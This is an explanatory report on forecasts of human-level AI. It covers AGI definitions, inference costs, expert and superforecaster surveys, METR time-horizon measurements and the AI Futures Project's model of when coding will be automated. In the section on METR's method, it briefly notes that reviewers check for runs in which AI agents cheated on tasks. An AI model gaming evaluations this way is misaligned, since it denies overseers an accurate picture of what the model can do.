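# Forecasts of human-level AI and the consequences of cheap cognitive labour

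## What human-level AI means and why its cost matters

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does cognitive work (thinking, writing, deciding and communicating) at least as well as people do. Cognitive labour is the paid part of that work that a person could do through a computer, such as drafting contracts, keeping accounts, writing software or answering customers. Many forecasters call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify and when one will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), using a different definition, put AGI at 2050.

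Human-level AI would change little for most workers if it were too expensive to use widely. If a system that reasoned as well as a good accountant cost a million dollars an hour to run, a few governments and laboratories might use it, but accountants would be unaffected. At a dollar an hour, the same system would affect what accountants earn, and through their earnings, the state's tax base and employees' bargaining power. Predicting how human-level AI will affect an economy therefore requires forecasting its cost as well as when it will arrive.

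### The argument in four steps

The economic argument works task by task.

1. An AI system comes to do some cognitive task as well as the people who do it for a living. Forecasters dispute when this will be true of most tasks, and they argue from surveys, from measured trends and from models in which AI speeds up its own development.

2. Anyone with enough computing power can then run copies of the system. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, note that the same AI runs on any sufficiently powerful computer, that a copy carries over everything the original has in memory, and that operators can start and halt copies to meet demand. Training another accountant takes years. Starting another copy takes a free chip, so the supply of the work comes to depend on how many chips there are and what else their owners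 want to do with them.

3. Buyers stop paying more for the human version than the AI version costs them. They do so only where they regard the two as equivalent. Some clients will want a person they can hold to account, or will simply prefer dealing with one, and a buyer who has to check the AI's work must add the checking to its price. What does an hour of AI work cost once all that is in the bill, and what then happens to wages?

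4. Competition among sellers of AI pushes the price of the task towards the cost of running the model. Without competition it need not go there: a company with the only capable model could charge slightly less than the human rate and keep the difference. How far the price eventually drops depends on how fast running costs fall, and on whether scarce chips hold them up.

Genewein and colleagues expect something close to this outcome and call it "Cognitive Industrialization". They argue that cheap, widely available AI would make suppliers interchangeable and turn the cognitive work AI can already do into a commodity, even if the most advanced models got no better. They also name several things that could weaken the effect. More capable models may need much more computing power, and a large share of useful work may require those models. In contests such as cyber-defence, lower prices may lead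 both attackers and defenders to buy far more AI labour. Developers may also keep new computing power for their own research.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is about the price of a task, and we can't infer from it what the person who used to do it will earn. Genewein and colleagues accept that many cognitive tasks may still require people, and that these would then become bottlenecks for everything that depends on them. A translator whose translations have lost their market value might earn less, or might move to one of those tasks and earn more. Working out which is more likely requires a model of the whole economy.

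### What it costs to run a model

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token can be as short as one character or as long as a word, and averages about three-quarters of a word in English. Developers charge by the token, and they charge more per token for the text a model produces than for the text it receives.

The charge reflects the use of compute, or computing power, which people measure in arithmetical operations or numbers of AI chips. A developer uses a great deal of compute to train a model once, and then some more each time the model performs a task. Running the finished model is called inference. The "cost of running the model" in the argument above is the cost of inference, which covers chip time, electricity and the upkeep of the data centre.

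The cost of a single legal memo shows the orders of magnitude involved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for what were then the company's most capable models. Suppose a law firm gives such a model a 30,000-word case file and asks for a 1,500-word memo, and the model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning in the process.

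| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case file (input) | 40,000 | $8 | $0.32 |
| Reasoning (output) | 10,000 | $40 | $0.40 |
| Memo (output) | 2,000 | $40 | $0.08 |
| Total | 52,000 | | $0.80 |

Half of the bill is for output, which for a reasoning model can include internal tokens that do not appear in the answer, as OpenAI explains. The same memo would have cost a dollar at the previous version's prices of $10 and $50 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

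The cost of a task can depend more on how the model works than on the price per token. An agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself in many steps, may process the whole file again at each step. Fifty passes over 40,000 tokens make two million input tokens, which cost $16 at the standard rate, before any charge for output. Separate rates for text that the servers have kept from an earlier request reduce such bills. The price per token is thus a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, especially if the first attempt fails and someone has to run it again.

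The list price also differs from the running cost because it includes whatever margin the developer can get. Developers need a margin to recover the cost of training. Competition from open-weight models partly limits that margin. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Hosting companies can sell the use of these models without having to earn back the cost of training, so the price tends to stay near the cost of chip time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap had briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. If the lag stays under a year, a developer can charge a monopolist's price for any given ability for only about that long, though it could do so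 indefinitely for its newest abilities, which some buyers will always want.

### The thresholds forecasters use

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how much capability they require. An overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also lists a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from matching unskilled people to outperforming every skilled person, and a definition based on earning $100 billion in profit. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that earned $100 billion in profit would have to be affordable to somebody, but a system could meet the charter's definition and still be ruinously expensive.

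The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely given up the word in favour of narrower milestones. Three of them recur in its forecasts:

- An Automated Coder is AI for which the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI for which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than swap it for the world's best researchers working without AI.
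- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attaches a compute budget to each. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, gave its panel a definition of AGI that limits cost in money rather than compute. The system must be available to buy and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its inference may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

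| Threshold | Work it covers | Human yardstick | Limit on compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | The company's coders, without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | The world's best researchers, without AI | 1% of the company's compute, plus the coder's 5% |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs | Top experts | Any 10% of those jobs on half of US AI compute |
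| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times the cost of human labour |

Only the limit in the last row refers to what people earn. A company that spent $10 billion a year on compute and employed 1,000 software engineers could spend $500 million a year on its Automated Coder, or $500,000 for each engineer, and stay within its limit. That may be a bargain for an AI company in a race, but an insurance firm could learn very little from it about whether to replace its own programmers. The budget for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is looser still. A system that only just met it would need about five times as much AI compute as the United States has to do all those remote jobs at once. Such a system could satisfy the definition in full while most office workers kept working because there were too few chips to replace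 them.

The AI Futures Project used to include low cost in its milestones. The *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied the group's 2025 scenario AI 2027, required a superhuman AI researcher to do the job of the best human researcher "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". By December 2025 the group had dropped the requirement that the AI match the company's best researchers while running thirty times as fast and in thirty times their number. Forecasts made before and after that change use the same label for different events.

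A definition of human-level AI that includes a cost limit could be met years later than one that doesn't. Nobody knows what the first system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals will cost, but suppose it costs 100 times as much as they do. It would meet a definition based on ability alone as soon as it appeared. To come within the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost, its cost would have to fall twentyfold. If the cost fell by a factor *f* each year, that would take ln(20)/ln(*f*) years. With a fourfold yearly fall, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, it would take a little over two years. If only the hardware improved, at the 1.5-fold yearly rate they give for it, it would take more than seven. A system that started at five times the human cost would meet both definitions at once, provided it was on sale.

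The wording of a question affects forecast dates even when cost plays no part. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, though the two milestones sound nearly the same.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, even though it requires more ability than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The panel's date is later partly because its question sets a cost limit, requires the system to be on sale, and counts AGI as having arrived only when most of the panel agree that it has. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.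 The panel also answered in April and May 2026, half a year before Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast. The rest of the gap presumably reflects a real disagreement about how quickly AI is improving.

### Existence, affordability and use

The arrival of human-level AI can mean the date when a system first exists, the date when it becomes cheaper than the people who do the same work, or the date when employers use it widely. Some early forecasters distinguished between the first two. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on cheaper personal computers.

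Genewein and colleagues give a more recent example. If running costs fall fourfold a year, a workload that needs $1 billion of compute today will need about $250,000 worth in six years and a little under $1,000 worth in ten. Two people who agree on how AI will develop could therefore date the same ability a decade apart, if one counts from the first demonstration and the other from the first ordinary customer. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI falls between those two points. Many firms could afford it at five times the cost of a person, but most would still hire the person unless they needed the work done overnight or in large volume.

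When AI becomes cheaper than people also varies by task and place. Software that costs less than a lawyer in Zurich may still cost more than one in Lagos, and AI may become cheaper than people for routine correspondence years before it does for audits. A single forecast year is therefore at best an average across tasks and places.

Wide use can lag further, because firms have to reorganise work around a new tool, regulators have to permit it and customers have to trust it. One forecast that includes this lag, discussed by a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In its central scenario, AI actually does half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level. Even if AI reached it in 2027, people could still hold most knowledge jobs into the mid-2030s.

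## What surveys and forecasting panels expect

The 2050 date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The largest group, 119 people, works on AI policy, and the rest are computer scientists, economists and people from industry. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to about 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

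In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, if it did. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

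The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall chance for each year.

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. The products are approximate because the median expert on the first question may not be the median expert on the second. A government wanting to know how soon it might need a plan would probably learn more from the 20% chance by 2039 than from either median.

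It is also not entirely clear which event the panel's dates refer to. In the main text of its summary, the institute uses the definition given earlier, which refers to a 90th-percentile professional and limits the cost to five times that of a human. In a footnote, it describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best people at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's description requires more ability but sets no cost limit.

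### Forecasting a future agreement

Nobody has a test that covers 90% of the tasks in every office occupation, so people could keep arguing about whether AGI exists long after it arrives. A panel vote would give the institute a definite outcome to score forecasts against. But forecasters then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2040, and expects half the panel to dispute it until 2045, should answer 2045. An easily impressed panel could also declare AGI too early. The institute has announced surveys only through 2028, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical, and forecasters must guess who would be voting.

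A related question caused a dispute over the panel's first report. The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompete any human software engineer. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario and 23% the rapid one. The institute at first reported the second figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it was a predicted share of panellists.

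Critics objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert could be sure how AI would develop and still answer 23%, because they expected 23% of the panel to call the result rapid. The expected share equals the probability only if the panel would be unanimous whatever happened. The institute defended the method, which lets it reward accurate answers, but reworded the result as an expected share of the panel.

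The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that the share will pass one half, but the result still depends on who judges. One critic thought that even the slow sketch came close to describing AGI, while a member of the institute's team replied that some respondents believed AI had already reached that level. If informed people disagree that much about current systems, it could take years after AGI arrives for them to agree that it has.

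### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues is the best-known example of how a question's wording changes the forecast date. The median forecast was 2047 for questions about every task and 2116 for questions about every occupation. The surveyed researchers also put a 10% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*).

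An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. Yet the date respondents gave for occupations was 69 years later than the one they gave for tasks. "Task" may have made them think of something a researcher could test, and "occupation" of a surgeon with patients, a licence and a hospital to answer to. They may also have taken "automation" to mean adoption. Either way, AI researchers as a group don't seem to have a settled view of the date.

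The survey's definition also includes a cost condition. The first survey in the series, in 2016, defined the milestone as the time when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as quoted in Rose Hadshar's analysis, written with the institute, of an earlier forecasting tournament. That is much stricter than a limit of five times the human cost, and it covers physical work as well. The 2023 survey nevertheless produced a median three years earlier than the expert panel's. The difference in definitions can't explain this, because a stricter definition should produce a later date.

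The tournament that Hadshar analysed shows a similar inconsistency. In 2022 the institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months of forecasting and debate. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI existed. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked directly about AGI and about an economic boom large enough to count as "transformative".

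| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 45.5% |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The event in the middle row has twenty more years to happen than the one in the first, but both groups thought it less likely. Some of the difference may come from who answered, because about 30 superforecasters and a dozen experts took the first question, compared with 78 and 59 for the second. Timing should have raised the estimates for the second, because OpenAI released ChatGPT during the follow-up, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. The more natural explanation is that Bostrom could recognise a system as AGI while it was still too expensive or too unreliable to replace workers. The middle row is therefore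 the relevant one for cheap cognitive labour.

Wording can have far larger effects on estimates of very small probabilities. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. Forecasts of AGI seldom involve probabilities that small, so there is no reason to expect wording to distort them as much.

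### How the forecasts have done

Most of the dates have moved closer. According to Hadshar, the researcher surveys' median was about 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023. O'Neill and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Forecasts on Metaculus, too, depend on the definition used. In October 2022, according to Hadshar, the site's median was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one.

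When forecasters repeatedly move a date earlier, it suggests that their previous forecasts were too late. Someone who expects to bring a date forward next year should bring it forward today. But forecasters who had used their information well could also make repeated revisions in one direction after a run of real surprises. The expert panel has been steadier. In 2025 and again in 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

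Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a more direct test of their accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI also beat expectations on three benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam knowledge and the reading of long texts. Across all four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

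The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did in 2024. The four AI results are also not fully independent tests, because all of them depended on better language models, and anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong on every question.

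Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in neither group beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The whole group's median forecast was more accurate than its typical member's, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions somewhat favoured the rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Even so, these results give little reason to consult a panel rather than extend the trend.

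Progress has surprised the newer panel too. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December had already happened. Part of the jump presumably reflects when METR published rather than when the ability appeared, but a forecast for December should have allowed for that.

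Mathematics moved faster still. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's second survey, asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems. Victoria Bazir, who summarised the forecasts for the site Aigazine, gives the experts' answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came in November 2026. That is consistent with a 20% forecast, and the experts also disagreed widely. A quarter had put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

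Forecasting itself is another case. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks the two are close. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. The panel had forecast when this would happen. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's short summary of those forecasts lost the nuance of the full report.

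Prominent individuals have tended to err in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known predictions about AI and had graded five by September. The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal. In the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site's focus on "the loudest" predictions probably favours rash ones.

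The errors may depend more on the kind of event being forecast than on the kind of forecaster. The panels expected test scores to improve more slowly than they did, while three of the four failed predictions were about AI doing people's jobs. The institute's definition of AGI falls between the two, because a system has to be able to perform the tasks of real occupations but employers don't have to adopt it. So we can't conclude from the panels' mistakes on benchmarks that 2050 is too late by a similar margin.

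Businesses have more practical knowledge of AI adoption, at least their own. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper on the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's website, compares firms' predictions of their AI use with what they later reported to the Census Bureau between 2023 and 2026. It finds that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and lately close to their predictions. Firms had frequent chances to check their forecasts against results and correct them, which nobody can yet do with forecasts about 2050.

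Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts covered periods of hours to years rather than decades. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. That comparison was about risk rather than AGI dates, but it suggests that forecasters' records on short-range questions would be little help in choosing between 2027 and 2050.

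### Who answers

Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public largely the same questions. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

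*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Park Jung-hwan's Korean summary of the report, describes differences between the two samples that affect the comparison. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees and did not weight their answers. Members of the public could answer "don't know", as 12–21% did depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If the people who said "don't know" would have leaned towards caution, the 39% is too high and the real gap is wider.

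Staff and the public had similar views of what AI could do at the time, according to Park, but they disagreed about the future and about how much time AI saves. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of the public said that it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. The researchers used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the US growth rate in 2030 that each person's answers implied. The median was 17.1% a year for staff and 5.4% for the public, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. These figures are model outputs, and respondents may not have thought about growth at all.

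Sacher and colleagues also found that the two groups linked AI to unemployment in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected more unemployment. The researchers see no sign that the groups hold different theories of the labour market, and attribute the gap to different experience of what AI can do. Anthropic's employees build and use the most advanced models every day, so they may have noticed abilities that the public hasn't.

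Selection could produce the same pattern. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to a company founded on that expectation, and those who stop believing it are more likely to leave. The staff also draw much of their experience from work at an AI company, where AI may save far more time than it would in a hospital or a town hall. They gain little by exaggerating in an internal poll, but they may find it easier to believe in a future that would make the company's shares valuable. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company of "true believers" and "IPO hopefuls" that had gone public by late November, three months after the poll.

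The expert panel's forecasts suggest that working in industry isn't enough to explain such optimism. In its first three surveys, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry professionals, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few to show whether employees of those companies have different expectations from everyone else.

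The public's answers are harder to reconcile with the panel's. The panel's own sample of the public usually expected slower progress than the experts did, and expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than the experts. Yet in Anthropic's survey almost two in five adults thought that a Nobel-level discovery was possible by 2030, and 44% thought so when the survey was repeated in September. Employed adults in the same survey expected AI to be able to do, on average, 28% of their own work by 2030. People may know too little about scientific research to see the obstacles, or think too highly of their own jobs. Either would produce a gap much like the one between "every task" and "every occupation", because AI would seem closer to matching people in general than to replacing any particular person.

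## Forecasts built on measured trends in AI ability

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Extending a trend in AI ability requires a way to measure it, and ordinary test scores work poorly because they stop at 100%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure with no upper limit, the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete.

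### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to complete each task as quickly as they can. It defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.

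From these results METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success on a task of any length. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*).

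Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports 50% horizons of 16 hours or more for leading models, and 80% horizons of three to four hours. If the horizons were exactly 16 and three hours, *b* would be about 0.83, and a firm that needed 99% success could give the model only tasks of up to about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the four-minute figure only illustrates how much the required reliability matters.

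A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average, and an AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks belonged to which group would get reliable work from such an AI by giving it only the tasks it always completes.

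### The latest horizons

Horizons have grown from minutes to days in under four years.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

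From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months overall, but growth has been faster for recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

By spring 2026 the best models could do so many of the tasks that METR declared any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

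Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there in the middle of 2028. At the older pace of seven months, it would get there in early 2030.

Even people close to the data have underestimated the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had made this forecast look much too conservative by early March.

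The time horizon of any one model is much less certain than the doubling time. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If METR's timed workers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings and would shift an extrapolated date by four or five months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time and has not been tested.

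The statistician William Fithian raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Fithian fits a more flexible curve and shows that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. This can't explain the later growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both already beyond that range, when the horizon rose more than fivefold in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

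A more serious reason to expect a slowdown is that companies have produced the recent gains by putting more and more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether it solved them. While reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget, companies could increase it much faster than the budget itself. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

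### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures progress without timing people. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models that were never tested on the same benchmark on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year.

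A point on the index has no meaning by itself, so a straight line on it could correspond to fast or slow progress in anything that matters to an employer. METR's corrected estimate for the period after 2023 is that horizons double every 129 days. At that rate, one doubling corresponds to about five ECI points. The AI Futures Project finds that the annual revenue of the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points. If both relationships held, another year at the present rate would bring horizons seven times as long and revenue almost nine times as large.

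Both trends depend on growth in compute that will be hard to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Unless training runs keep getting longer, the share of the world's chips used by the largest ones must double each year.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

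The AI Futures Project tries to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers, which neither a time horizon nor an ECI score shows. It does this by simulating a leading AI company. The simulation's central quantity is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The inputs include growth in compute and human research staff, how much AI already speeds up coding, and how good AI is at choosing experiments. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. The simulation produces a range of dates for the Automated Coder and for the more capable systems that follow.

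The simulation also needs the amount of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. Until the summer of 2026, the group derived this from time horizons alone. Each forecaster guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. But nobody knows what that horizon is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this a huge weakness and questions whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI might complete year-long projects from a clear description and still be unable to work out what a colleague wanted.

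In August the group therefore added two other ways of estimating the date. One uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecaster estimates current uplift and how quickly it is growing, and the model calculates when AI can do all of the coding. The other uses revenue. The forecaster guesses what the leading company will be earning by the time it has an Automated Coder, and the model extends the relationship between revenue and ability to that level. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company keeps for its own research.

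Each forecaster weights the three methods, then adjusts the combined result by judgement. The methods gave Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three calculations use the same simulation and the same person chose their inputs. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

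### How the dates moved

The group's median dates for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice in eight months.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Most of the April change came from METR's data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the new task set and new models implied faster growth. Kokotajlo therefore cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That judgement removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

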